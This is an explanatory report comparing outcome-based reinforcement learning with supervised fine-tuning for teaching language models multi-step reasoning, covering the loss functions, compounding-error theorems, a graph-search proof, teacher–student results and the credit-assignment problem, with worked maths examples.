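# Reinforcement learning from final answers compared with supervised fine-tuning on fixed solutions, for training language models to reason

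## The two training methods and the argument between them

A large language model can learn to solve problems that take several steps of reasoning, such as school mathematics, in two main ways. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model trains on worked solutions that a person or another model wrote beforehand, and each update makes it more likely to produce that text. In outcome-based reinforcement learning (RL), the model writes its own solutions, a program checks only the final answers, and each update makes the successful solutions more likely. Both come after pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns to predict text from a very large collection of documents. Many researchers think RL produces better reasoners. Others think that most of the difference disappears once SFT gets equally good data, and researchers tried to settle the question in many studies from 2025 and 2026.

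### How a model writes a solution

A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. At each position the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, which often has more than 50,000 entries. The software draws one token, appends it, and runs the model again on the longer text. The probability of a whole response is therefore a product:

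$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $x$ is the problem, $y$ is a response of $T$ tokens, $y_t$ is the token at position $t$, and $y_{<t}$ is all the tokens before it in the response. The model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, are written $\theta$.

RL's vocabulary comes from work on games and robots, and *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (Srivastava and Aggarwal, 2025) applies it to language models. The state is the problem plus the tokens so far, and an action is the choice of the next token. The model is the policy, written $\pi$, which is the rule that gives each possible action a probability. One complete response is a trajectory. On a reasoning problem, the trajectory usually consists of a chain of thought (the written working) followed by a final answer. This report calls a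 trajectory an "attempt" when the model in training sampled it; most papers call it a "rollout".

Strictly, a "base model" is a model that has only been pretrained, which continues text and does not reliably answer questions. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), a practitioner's book about small-scale training runs, gives the example of a base model that, given the prompt "What is the capital of France?", continues with a question about the capital of Germany, because quiz questions tend to come in lists. More loosely, the term means whatever model a training run starts from, which is the sense that matters for before-and-after comparisons.

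The verifier is the program or model that checks the final result and issues the reward. For arithmetic, it extracts a number from the response and compares it with a stored answer; for code, it runs tests. Even checking arithmetic takes some care. *Tulu 3* (2024), a report on an openly documented training recipe, found that accepting several answer formats instead of one when scoring models on competition mathematics could raise measured accuracy by up to ten points.

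### One problem under both methods

*ReFT* (Luong, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the comparison with a problem from GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems. Weng earns 12 dollars an hour babysitting and worked 50 minutes yesterday. How much did she earn? The dataset's solution converts 50 minutes to 50/60 = 5/6 of an hour and multiplies by 12 to get 10 dollars.

SFT uses that solution word for word. At each position, the training program feeds the model the reference text so far and adjusts the parameters to raise the probability of the next reference token. Suppose that after "50 minutes is equal to" the model gives "50/60" a probability of 0.3 (treating it as one token for simplicity). The loss at that position is $-\ln 0.3 \approx 1.20$, and if the update raises the probability to 0.6, the loss drops to about 0.51. Every other token is treated the same way, so a filler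 phrase like "we need to" counts as much as the arithmetic. The text stays the same on every pass through the data, so it can be called a fixed trajectory.

Outcome-based RL needs only the question and the number 10. Say the model samples four attempts:

| Attempt | Working | Answer | Reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 50/60 = 5/6 of an hour; 5/6 × 12 | 10 | 1 |
| B | 12/60 = 20 cents a minute; 0.20 × 50 | 10 | 1 |
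| C | 12 × 50 | 600 | 0 |
| D | 50 minutes is about half an hour; 12/2 | 6 | 0 |

The update raises the probability of A and B and, in most current algorithms, lowers that of C and D. The model receives no feedback that using a per-minute rate was sensible or that C left out a unit conversion. When the problem comes up again, the model samples new attempts from its updated policy. Data sampled from the current version of the model are called on-policy.

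### The two objectives

Yu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models*, define SFT as the minimising of a loss, which in compact form is:

$$L_{\mathrm{SFT}}(\theta) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln \pi_\theta(y_i^{*} \mid x_i)$$

The dataset holds $N$ pairs, each a problem $x_i$ with its written solution $y_i^{*}$, and the loss is an average over those pairs. Minimising the loss makes the given solutions as probable as possible. The probability of a response is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so its logarithm is a sum, and each token adds its own term to the loss, like the 1.20 for "50/60" above.

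Outcome-based RL maximises this instead:

$$J_{\mathrm{RL}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D},\; y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[\mathrm{KL}\left(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\right)\right]$$

$\mathbb{E}$ stands for an average, and the dataset $\mathcal{D}$ supplies only problems this time, each with whatever the verifier needs to check an answer. The model generates the response, $y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)$, and the verifier assigns it the reward $r(x,y)$. The second term penalizes the model for drifting from $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, a frozen reference model that is usually the one training started from. KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. *Tulu 3* reports that with a weaker penalty, models moved further from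 the starting point and their average scores across a wider set of tests typically fell.

The most important difference is the source of the solutions. SFT trains on fixed text, while in RL the policy being trained generates its own training data, so the data changes as the model does. SFT also provides a target for every token, whereas RL provides one number for an entire trajectory, which the model must finish generating before the verifier can score it. Verma reports that this generation accounts for most of the cost at scale. The exact reward values seem to be a matter of preference. *Tulu 3* gives 10 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, while Luong and colleagues give 1 for a correct answer and, optionally, 0.1 for a wrong answer that is a number.

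Few developers use only one method. Luong and colleagues run a few epochs of SFT before RL so that the model can produce something worth scoring, and Verma recommends the same order whenever a model cannot yet make a well-formed attempt. The dispute is mostly about how to train a model once it can make such attempts.

### Labels on the steps

A third option, step-level supervision (also called process supervision), gives each line of an attempt a label or score. In attempt C above, it would mark "12 × 50" as wrong because that line omits the conversion to hours. This is more informative than marking only the final answer, 600, as wrong, because it locates the error.

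Labels for individual steps are hard to obtain. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) at OpenAI used MATH, a set of harder mathematics problems. A program could check the final answers, but the team knew of no simple way to automate the checking of steps, so they had human labellers mark each step positive, negative or neutral. The resulting dataset has 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems, or nearly eleven labels per solution. To make each label more useful, the team picked wrong solutions that their current scoring model rated highly. Collecting human labels was still too expensive to repeat under different settings, so for controlled comparisons they used a large model in place of the labellers. This costs far less, but the model's mistakes carry over into the labels.

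Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, had worked on a smaller scale at DeepMind. They ended up with 9,856 step labels on 1,560 solutions, after throwing out about a fifth of the data because annotators disagreed too often or the problems were ambiguous. In both projects the labels trained a reward model, a second network that scores solutions, so the quality of the supervision depended on that network as well. (Some papers call such a learned scorer a "verifier" too, which can confuse.)

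Uesato and colleagues also class SFT on human solutions as a process-based method, because it trains the model to reproduce every step of the reference solution. This seems right. Outcome-based RL does without the step labels that step-level supervision needs, and without the written solutions that SFT uses instead of separate labels.

### A short history

Training a language model on its own successful reasoning goes back at least to March 2022. In *STaR*, Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) had a model write out reasoning for questions with known answers, fine-tuned it on the reasoning that led to the right answer, and repeated the loop. They wanted to avoid the expense of hand-written reasoning. They also noted that the loop approximates RL with a reward of 1 or 0, because wrong attempts then contribute nothing to the gradient and correct ones contribute what ordinary imitation of them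 would. In November 2022, Uesato and colleagues published the first comprehensive comparison of outcome and process supervision on a natural-language task. *Tulu 3* introduced the name "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards", or RLVR, in November 2024 and described the method as a simplified form of earlier approaches such as STaR. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a model trained with RL and no prior SFT. The slogan "SFT memorizes, RL generalizes" dates from the same year. Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, trace it to a paper by Chu and colleagues that used synthetic tasks.

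### The argument in five premises

The case for outcome-based RL is scattered over many papers. Put together, it runs as follows.

1. A fixed solution shows one route and none of the learner's own mistakes. Luong and colleagues observe that a mathematics dataset usually has a single annotated path per question, although several valid ones often exist. A model that trains only on the 5/6-of-an-hour solution never sees the per-minute route. Nor does it see the slip in attempt C, yet in use it has to continue from its own text, slips included.

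2. A score on the final answer is enough to improve the steps. *The Imitation Game* (2026), a paper on reasoning through code, puts the point in terms of freedom: since the reward concerns only the outcome, the model can try many paths and keep the ones that work. This premise is less obvious than it looks. A single number has to cover a solution that may run to thousands of tokens, and *Enhancing Language Model Reasoning with Structured Multi-Level Modeling* (2026) calls such rewards "weakly informative" about which part of a long solution deserves the credit.

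3. Comparing attempts shows which are better, and a single reference cannot. With the four babysitting attempts in hand, an algorithm can move probability away from C and D and towards A and B. A lone reference solution has no rival beside it. Training raises its probability whether it is better than what the model would have written or merely different.

4. Sampling reaches solutions that the data lack. DeepSeek-AI (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, gave this as the reason for skipping SFT, on the hypothesis that human reasoning patterns might limit the model's exploration. Verma puts it as a matter of ceilings: imitation can at best match the demonstrator, while RL can go as far as the reward can recognise good work. Beating the demonstrations is not the same as exceeding what the base model could already do, however, and the two claims need separate evidence.

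5. The trained model is therefore more accurate, transfers better to other tasks and forgets less of what it knew. On accuracy, Luong and colleagues took CodeLLAMA, a 7-billion-parameter model, from 43.6% on GSM8K with SFT to 53.3% with RL on the same training questions. On transfer, *CEDAR-GRPO* (2026) compares the two methods on one pool of tasks in one response format. Outcome-based RL beat SFT on every held-out task with one base model and on 9 of 11 with another, although the SFT solutions were synthetic and better ones might have done better. On forgetting, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, found that RL preserved earlier abilities significantly better than SFT at similar performance on the new task.

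The "therefore" in that last premise needs support, because RL could produce the better model for reasons that have little to do with rewards or comparisons. The three main replies all rely on this possibility. In a typical setup, the RL run trains on eight attempts per problem and the SFT run on one solution, and the model being trained generates the RL data itself.

The first argument is that well-chosen imitation data close the gap between SFT and RL. In *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that SFT transferred about as well as RL when it had as many attempts to learn from as RL did, though much of their best data came from a model already trained with RL.

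The second view is that the benefit comes from the source of the data, not from the reward. *On-Policy Supervised Fine-Tuning for Efficient Reasoning* (2026) draws this conclusion from experiments with plain SFT. Training on fresh samples from the current model shortened solutions without loss of accuracy, while training on samples from an older version did much worse.

The third is that RL mostly makes existing abilities more reliable. In Verma's small-scale runs, first-attempt accuracy rose by about two points, while the share of problems the model solved at least once in 64 attempts fell by about three.

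## What imitating a fixed solution teaches and what it omits

The first premise in the argument for RL, that a fixed solution shows one route and none of the learner's own mistakes, is clearly true of the data. Whether this makes the trained model worse depends on how the SFT loss affects the routes not shown, and on how often the model, working alone, reaches a point that its training solutions don't cover.

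### What one update does to other correct routes

The model first computes a score for each token, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing by the total. Write $z_v$ for the score of token $v$. The slope of the SFT loss at position $t$ is

$$\frac{\partial\,[-\log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})]}{\partial z_v} = \pi_\theta(v \mid x, y_{<t}) - \mathbf{1}[v = y_t]$$

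where the last term is 1 for the reference token and 0 for every other token. Training moves the scores against this slope, so the reference token's score rises and every other score falls in proportion to that token's current probability.

Suppose that at the start of the babysitting problem the model assigns probability 0.3 to "50/60", which opens the reference solution, 0.5 to "12/60", which opens the per-minute route, and 0.2 to everything else. The update pushes "50/60" up by 0.7 units and "12/60" down by 0.5. The most probable alternative is pushed down the most, even though it is correct here. A wrong opening with the same probability would be pushed down just as much. This would matter little if the dataset held both solutions equally often, because minimizing the loss would then produce a mixture of the two. Usually the dataset holds only one, so *RASFT* (2026) proposes imitating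 a reference less closely where it fits the model's own policy badly or adds nothing to it.

The loss weights every token equally, but improbable tokens dominate the update, whether they carry a key step or just unusual phrasing. By the formula above, a reference token with probability 0.99 gets a push of 0.01, while one with probability 0.01 gets a push of 0.99. Yu and colleagues list many proposals for weighting tokens unequally, some of which conflict. One group of methods keeps the tokens with the highest loss, while another method trains only on tokens to which the model already assigns high probability. Yu and colleagues point out that probability alone is a poor way to distinguish a hard reasoning step from noise.

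*Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations* (Joshi, Li and colleagues, 2025) is a theoretical study of questions with multiple correct answers. The user needs only one correct answer, but SFT tries to reproduce how the demonstrator chooses among them. This works well if the demonstrator's policy comes from a small set of possible policies. If one assumes only that the rule for what counts as correct comes from a small set $\mathcal{R}$, maximising likelihood can fail to learn, even from flawless demonstrations. The paper constructs a different learner that succeeds in this setting, with a number of demonstrations that grows only with $\log|\mathcal{R}|$. SFT's failures can therefore come partly from maximising likelihood, and demonstrations may contain more information than SFT extracts.

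### Errors that compound

The lack of mistakes in the data was already a concern in imitation learning, in which a system learns to copy an expert's decisions, for instance in driving. A learner that drifts off the expert's path meets situations that the expert's data do not cover. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that this leads to a bound on how much worse the learner does than the expert, which grows with the square of the task's length.

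The reasoning is short. Let the learner err with probability at most $\varepsilon$ at each step, measured on the situations the expert meets, and let the task have $T$ steps. In the worst case, a first error at step $t$ leaves the learner lost, and it errs on all the $T-t+1$ steps from there on. The expected number of mistakes is then at most

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \varepsilon\,(T-t+1) = \varepsilon\,\frac{T(T+1)}{2}$$

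With an error rate of 0.1% per step and 100 steps, the bound is about 5 mistakes, compared with 0.1 if one mistake did not lead to others. Doubling the number of steps roughly quadruples the bound.

The square appears because this counts mistakes at every step. When a mathematics problem gives one point for the final answer, a solution that goes wrong can lose only that point, so the same reasoning gives a bound of order $\varepsilon T$, which is still bad for a solution of several thousand tokens. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) summarises a similar argument about language models by the AI researcher Yann LeCun: if each token has error probability $e$, a response of $n$ tokens is correct with probability $(1-e)^n$. At $e = 0.001$, that is 37% for 1,000 tokens and under 1% for 5,000. *Beyond Exponential Decay* objects that taking the majority answer over several samples improves accuracy,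 which it treats as evidence against uniform compounding. This objection seems weak, because a majority vote can also work when errors are independent, as long as the wrong answers differ from one another. A simpler flaw in LeCun's formula is that it assumes a model never corrects a mistake.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, measured how models perform after an error. They gave each model a dictionary that assigns a number to each word, then named one word per turn and asked for the running total. The models answered without written reasoning. Nearly all were close to perfect on the first turn, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, completed 15 turns without a mistake in fewer than half of its runs. The team then edited the conversation history to contain a chosen share of wrong totals. The more wrong totals it contained, the less accurate the models were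 at turn 100, and this held for larger models too.

These models became more likely to make an error after earlier errors, whereas LeCun's formula uses a constant error rate. Sinha and colleagues suspect that training to predict the most likely next token is responsible, since a history full of errors makes another error a likely continuation. "Thinking" models, which write out long reasoning before they answer, did not show the effect. That fits the first premise, but these models differ from the others in both their training and how much they write, so the experiment cannot show that RL caused the recovery.

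### When imitation avoids the problem

Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that imitation with the logarithmic loss, which is the loss SFT uses, need not get worse with length at all. Let $J(\pi)$ be a policy's expected total reward, $\pi^*$ the expert, and $\hat\pi$ the imitator after training on $n$ expert trajectories. For an expert that always acts the same way in the same situation, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

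$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi) \le 8R\,\frac{\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

$R$ is the range of the total reward, which is 1 when the final answer is graded right or wrong, and $|\Pi|$ is the number of policies the model could represent. The length $T$ does not appear.

The proof uses the probability that the expert and the imitator disagree anywhere in a solution, instead of their error at each step. They follow the same path until they first disagree, so this probability is the same whether one follows the expert's text or the imitator's. Low error on the expert's solutions therefore implies low error on the imitator's own text. The logarithmic loss controls this probability because its sum over the tokens is a loss on the whole solution.

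The bound is too loose to use as a forecast. At 32 bits per parameter, a 7-billion-parameter model would need more than a trillion demonstrations before the right-hand side fell below 1. The bound is still useful because it does not contain $T$. In Foster and colleagues' experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, the imitator's shortfall did not grow with length. The results of their small language experiments were mostly consistent with this, though less clear.

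The theorem assumes that the model can represent the expert exactly and that the total reward stays within a fixed range. It also assumes that every step uses the same parameters, as in a transformer, because otherwise $\log|\Pi|$ grows with length. The expert must also be deterministic, which people who write solutions are not. For an expert with some randomness, the guarantee weakens from $1/n$ to $1/\sqrt{n}$, so halving the shortfall takes four times as many solutions instead of twice as many.

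The first condition looks the most fragile. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, examined what happens when no setting of the model's parameters reproduces the expert, as may be the case when a small student imitates a large teacher. The error then depends on length again. In some cases the best available model is at a squared distance of $\varepsilon^2$ from the expert, but next-token training finds one at order $\varepsilon^2 T$. In general, no loss that sums separate terms for each token can avoid a factor of order $T$. A different estimator can, but Rohatgi and colleagues call it computationally impractical.

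A model can also fail to match an expert because the expert has information the model lacks. A textbook writer usually knows which approach works before writing the first line of a solution. A model that imitates that confident first line will sometimes pick the wrong approach, and the textbook solution does not show what to do next.

### A theorem about dead ends

Wei and Kim (2026), in *Provable Benefits of RLVR over SFT for Reasoning Models*, proved a theorem about this situation. They represent reasoning as finding a path through a graph. A single edge leads from the start to a fork with $W$ branches. Each branch is a chain of $K$ stages that ends in a leaf, and one of the leaves is the target. A stage is a pair of nodes with $L$ parallel edges between them, like a step that can be phrased in $L$ equivalent ways. A single edge links each stage to the next.

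The model's only input is the last edge it crossed and the direction of travel, and from this it selects the next edge. It can turn around at any node inside a branch. After pretraining, it has learned the graph and selects each available edge with equal probability.

SFT trains this model on shortest paths, which go straight down the correct branch to the leaf. The model's choices do not depend on the target, so it cannot copy the expert's choice of branch. With $W = 3$, it starts down a wrong branch two-thirds of the time. This violates Foster and colleagues' first condition, so the two results do not contradict each other.

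When $L = 5$, a model returning from a dead end reaches the far side of a stage, where five edges lead back and one leads forward again. If it chooses uniformly, it keeps retreating with probability 5/6. At the near side, one edge leads back towards the fork and five lead forward across the stage, so the probability of retreating further is 1/6. SFT drives the probability of continuing forward to 1 when the model is already moving forward. But the training paths contain no backward moves, so the loss has no terms for them, and SFT doesn't change either retreat probability.

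With this combination, one wrong choice during the retreat sends the model all the way back to the dead end. Clearing a stage takes on average 6/5 tries at the far side and 6 at the near side. Their product is a factor of 7.2 per stage, and these factors multiply across stages.

RL starts from the same pretrained model and uses its own attempts. The verifier stops an attempt when it reaches the target, and the reward is 1 minus a penalty for each step taken. For a model on its way back, let $\theta_{\text{back}}$ and $\theta_{\text{fwd}}$ be the scores of the two possible choices in state $s$. Wei and Kim show that during training, with $\tau$ for training time,

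$$\frac{d}{d\tau}\left(\theta_{\text{back}} - \theta_{\text{fwd}}\right) = \operatorname{sign}\,\mathbb{E}_g\big[d_g(s)\,\big(h_g(\text{fwd}) - h_g(\text{back})\big)\big]$$

Here $g$ is the target leaf, $d_g(s)$ is the expected number of visits to $s$ before the model reaches $g$, and $h_g$ is the expected number of steps remaining after each choice. If turning forward takes more steps on average, the model becomes more likely to keep retreating. SFT makes no such update, because $s$ never appears in its data.

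Early in training, facing backward in the middle of a branch can be a false sign of a dead end. The model may have just made a needless U-turn on the correct branch, in which case it should go forward. These U-turns disappear as forward movement becomes reliable. Facing backward then means that there is a dead end behind the model, so retreating is the better choice everywhere. Wei and Kim prove that all the retreat probabilities approach 1.

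The table gives the orders of magnitude of the search times for $W = 3$ and $L = 5$, without constant factors.

| Model | Order | $K = 3$ | $K = 10$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RL | $WK$ | 9 | 30 |
| SFT on shortest paths | at least $WL^K$ | 375 | about 29 million |
| The same SFT model, barred from repeating an edge in the same direction | $WKL$ | 45 | 150 |

The SFT entry, $WL^K$, is a lower bound. Wei and Kim state it as the exact order, but their appendix proves only the bound, and the recurrence they use grows by a factor of 7.2 per stage, not 5. By that recurrence, backing out of a single wrong branch takes about 1,580 steps at $K = 3$ and about 1.6 billion at $K = 10$. The constant for RL is small. In a simulation with 15 branches of 15 stages, the search time settled at 900 steps, or $4WK$.

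It is hard to say how much of this carries over to language models. The theorem's model has a memory of only one edge, while a transformer has access to all its earlier working. The table's last row suggests that memory matters a lot, since a simple ban on repeats removes the exponential scaling. The theorem's model also has separate parameters for each situation, so training it to move forward cannot affect how it retreats, whereas in a neural network such training could help or hurt. A real base model has also been trained on plenty of text in which people correct themselves, so it should start with something better than a uniform guess. Finally, the proof assumes exact gradients (RL uses only their signs), a perfect pretrained map of the graph, and SFT data with no detours.

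The reward is also a little unusual, because an attempt ends only when it reaches the target. Every attempt therefore eventually earns the 1, and rewards differ only because of length. Without the length penalty, RL in this analysis would learn nothing. Wei and Kim expect a fixed step limit to work equally well but do not prove it.

### The same loss with different solutions

For their third result, Wei and Kim apply ordinary SFT to the same pretrained model, but train it on the paths that the finished RL model produces, including its wrong branches and retreats. The new model also finds the target in time of order $WK$. SFT uses the same loss function as before, so the earlier exponential search time came from the choice of solutions. They also ran a simulation in which SFT covered a random share of the retreating states, and search times fell as the share rose.

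RL produced the useful paths here, but other methods can produce them too. In *Stream of Search (SoS)*, Gandhi, Lee and colleagues (2024) used ordinary programs to write out the search process for Countdown, a game in which the player combines four numbers by arithmetic to reach a target number. They trained two copies of a 250-million-parameter model from scratch on the same 500,000 problems with the same next-token loss. The training data for one copy contained only the shortest solution to each problem, while the data for the other contained the full record of a search by one of 12 simple strategies, including failed combinations and returns to earlier positions.

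Only about 57% of those searches reached the target, so the second model was trained on 285,000 correct solutions, compared with 500,000 for the first. It still scored 51.27% on new problems, while the first scored 25.73%. Some of the gain must come from the format, because a model that searches can try many combinations in one response, while the other makes only one attempt. But a model can only use those extra attempts if its training data include examples of backing up and trying again.

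Many datasets of fixed solutions leave out wrong turns, but people can add them. The loss can also be part of the problem, since Joshi and colleagues' result concerns a failure of likelihood as a training objective. A separate remedy is to have the expert annotate the learner's own attempts, which raises the question of where training data should come from.

### The demonstrator as a ceiling

Verma's claim that an imitator can at best equal its demonstrator is a stronger one, because it would hold however good the selection of solutions was. There is a theorem behind it. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, consider $k$ experts who contribute equally to a dataset, and a learner with unlimited data that imitates the mixture perfectly. If $V(f)$ is the average reward of policy $f$, the imitator $\bar f$ gets

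$$V(\bar f) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} V(f_i) \le \max_i V(f_i)$$

An average cannot exceed its largest member, so the ceiling holds.

A model that imitates an expert perfectly is limited to the expert's accuracy only if it samples from its probabilities unchanged. Most systems let the user lower the "temperature", which concentrates probability on the most likely options. Suppose an expert finds the right move 60% of the time in every position and otherwise plays at random. A perfect imitator sampled normally is also right about 60% of the time. If it always plays its most probable move, it is always right, because the expert's errors are spread over many different moves. When the model imitates many experts, choosing the most probable move amounts to taking a majority vote among them.

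Zhang and colleagues tested this on chess, with models that saw only the moves of human games. A model trained on games by players rated up to 1000 reached a rating of about 1500 at a temperature near zero, and so did one trained on players rated up to 1300. A third, trained on players rated up to 1500, did not surpass those players, which the team attributes to less diverse data. Voting removes errors that differ from player to player, but not those that most players share. In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (2025), Abreu, Zhang and colleagues call this mechanism skill denoising and add two others, skill selection and skill generalization, which also depend on diverse data.

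SFT can also raise a student well above its teacher in mathematics. Yuan, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing Strong Reasoning from Weak Supervision*, fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on solutions by a 1.5-billion-parameter one. On MATH problems, the teacher scored 59.0% and the student started at 60.2%. SFT on all the teacher's solutions raised the student's score to 71.2%, and SFT on only those with correct answers raised it to 79.0%. RL on the same student gave 80.2%. The student apparently had knowledge that the teacher lacked, and learned from the teacher a way of working that used it.

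This result is only partly due to imitation, because RL had trained the teacher and the filter that kept correct solutions relied on the same kind of answer check that supplies the reward in RL. The filter mattered even more with a weaker teacher, which scored 32.2%. Training on its unfiltered solutions lowered the student's score to 52.0%, while training on only the correct ones raised it to 69.2%.

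A stronger teacher does not reliably produce a stronger student. *Learning to Learn from Context* (2026) compared students trained on different teachers' answers to identical prompts. The strongest teacher (27.0) produced the weakest student (19.7), and a middling teacher produced the best one (22.8). The weakest student had picked up the length of its teacher's reasoning but not the quality. *AutoMaster* (2026) kept the teacher, the number of demonstrations and the SFT recipe fixed, and changed only how the teacher generated demonstrations and which ones went into the dataset. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of command-line tasks, ordinary demonstrations raised a 9-billion-parameter student's score from 25.47% to 26.59%, while AutoMaster's demonstrations raised it to 35.58%.

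A demonstrator's score is therefore a poor guide to the imitator's limit. Imitation still cannot reach what people can judge but not demonstrate, which is a narrower form of Verma's point. In the Countdown experiment, for example, Gandhi and colleagues' search model was slightly less accurate after imitation alone than the average of the 12 strategies it had learned from. Further training on its own attempts, with a check for correctness, let it solve 36% of the previously unsolved problems, including some that none of the 12 strategies could solve.

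## How a score on the final answer improves the steps before it

In the Countdown experiment, checking only the final result was enough to improve a model's search. The second premise of the argument for RL is that this works for reasoning in general. The mathematics behind it is short and also shows why RL needs so many attempts.

### One score for every token

Leave the KL penalty aside and take a single problem $x$. The expected reward is the average of $r(x,y)$ over all the responses the model could write, weighted by their probabilities:

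$$J(\theta) = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\, r(x,y)$$

Training needs the gradient of $J$, the direction in which to move the parameters so that $J$ rises fastest. Only $\pi_\theta$ depends on the parameters, so the gradient is $\sum_y r(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$. This sum has far too many terms to compute. But the chain rule gives $\nabla \pi = \pi\,\nabla \log \pi$, which turns the sum into an average that a program can estimate by sampling:

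$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\Big[r(x,y)\sum_{t=1}^{T}\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\Big]$$

The inner sum runs over tokens for the same reason as in the SFT loss. Williams (1992) named this family of algorithms REINFORCE in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on training language models, derives most current methods from the same formula.

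Each term in the inner sum is the direction that makes one token more probable, the same direction SFT would take if the attempt were a reference solution. The reward is outside the sum, so every token in an attempt has the same multiplier, whether it carries the key idea or is a comma. Training never has to differentiate the verifier, so the verifier can be any program that returns a number.

One attempt cannot show which of its tokens deserved the reward, but an average over attempts can. Let $s$ be the text so far, let $Q(s,v)$ be the probability that an attempt ends in a right answer if the next token is $v$, and let $V(s)$ be that probability before the model has chosen the next token. By the softmax formula from the discussion of SFT, an attempt that passes through $s$ pushes the score of token $v$ by $r\,(\mathbf{1}[v=y_t]-\pi_\theta(v\mid s))$. Averaged over everything the model might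 write from $s$ onwards, the push is

$$\pi_\theta(v \mid s)\,\big(Q(s,v) - V(s)\big)$$

So, on average, training raises the probability of a token that improves the chance of a right answer and lowers the probability of one that hurts it. Tokens that make no difference get an average push of zero. The difference $Q-V$ is called the token's advantage. The final scores therefore contain information about individual steps, and the remaining question is how many attempts it takes to extract it.

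### A three-step problem

Pens come in packs of three, at 2 dollars a pack. Ana buys 12 pens and pays with a 20-dollar note. How much change does she get? The solution takes three steps, which find that she buys 4 packs, spends 8 dollars and gets 12 dollars in change. Suppose the model samples six attempts, and the three that end in the correct answer get a reward of 1 while the others get 0. Most algorithms subtract the average reward, here 0.5, from each attempt's reward before multiplying the result by the gradient of that attempt's log-probability. The subtraction reduces noise and makes failures count against the steps that preceded them.

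| Attempt | Packs | Cost | Change | Reward | Multiplier |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 12 ÷ 3 = 4 | 4 × 2 = 8 | 20 − 8 = 12 | 1 | +0.5 |
| B | 12 ÷ 3 = 4 | 2 + 2 + 2 + 2 = 8 | 20 − 8 = 12 | 1 | +0.5 |
| C | 12 ÷ 3 = 4 | 4 × 2 = 8 | 20 − 8 = 13 | 0 | −0.5 |
| D | 12 ÷ 2 = 6 | 6 + 2 = 8 | 20 − 8 = 12 | 1 | +0.5 |
| E | 12 ÷ 2 = 6 | 6 × 2 = 12 | 20 − 12 = 8 | 0 | −0.5 |
| F | 12 − 3 = 9 | 9 × 2 = 18 | 20 − 18 = 2 | 0 | −0.5 |

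Two of these updates push some steps in the wrong direction. The first two steps of C are right, but the update makes them less likely because of a mistake in the subtraction. D contains two mistakes that cancel out, and the update makes both more likely. Even so, the multipliers for dividing 12 by 3 add up to +0.5, and those for the other openings add up to −0.5. The right first step becomes more likely overall because it is followed by a right answer more often than the other openings are.

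With so few attempts, the tally could easily have come out the other way. Suppose the model starts with the right step, dividing by 3, half of the time, and then reaches a right answer in 40% of cases, compared with 5% after any other opening. The average reward is then 0.225, and the average push on the right opening is 0.5 × (0.40 − 0.225), or about 0.09. A single attempt pushes in the wrong direction about a third of the time, usually because the model started correctly but made a mistake later. The standard deviation of one attempt's push is about 0.19, more than twice the average. Averaging over $n$ attempts divides the standard deviation by $\sqrt{n}$, so it is nearly as large as the average push with six attempts and less than a quarter as large with a hundred.

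(Averaging does not remove every unfair update. Once the model has written "6 packs", adding 2 really does produce the right answer to this problem, every time. Only other problems, with other numbers, can discourage it.)

### The credit-assignment objection

Credit assignment means working out which steps deserve credit or blame for a result, and many researchers consider it the main weakness of outcome-based RL. In *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy told Patel that the method was "sucking supervision through a straw", because a minute of work yields one number, which training spreads over every token. His complaint is mostly about attempts like D, or ones that try several wrong approaches before reaching the answer, since the update reinforces the wrong approaches too. He called RL terrible, but considered imitation, which came before it, much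 worse.

The problem gets worse as solutions get longer. If ten tokens in a thousand decide the outcome, training doesn't make the other 990 more or less likely on average, but it still adds noise to each one. *InT* (2026) argues that with hundreds of steps, the noise can overwhelm the signal and stop learning. The problem is even greater when a model works as an agent, using software tools over many turns. The survey *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026) gives the example of a wrong tool call in the third turn that gets the same penalty as dozens of correct actions after it.

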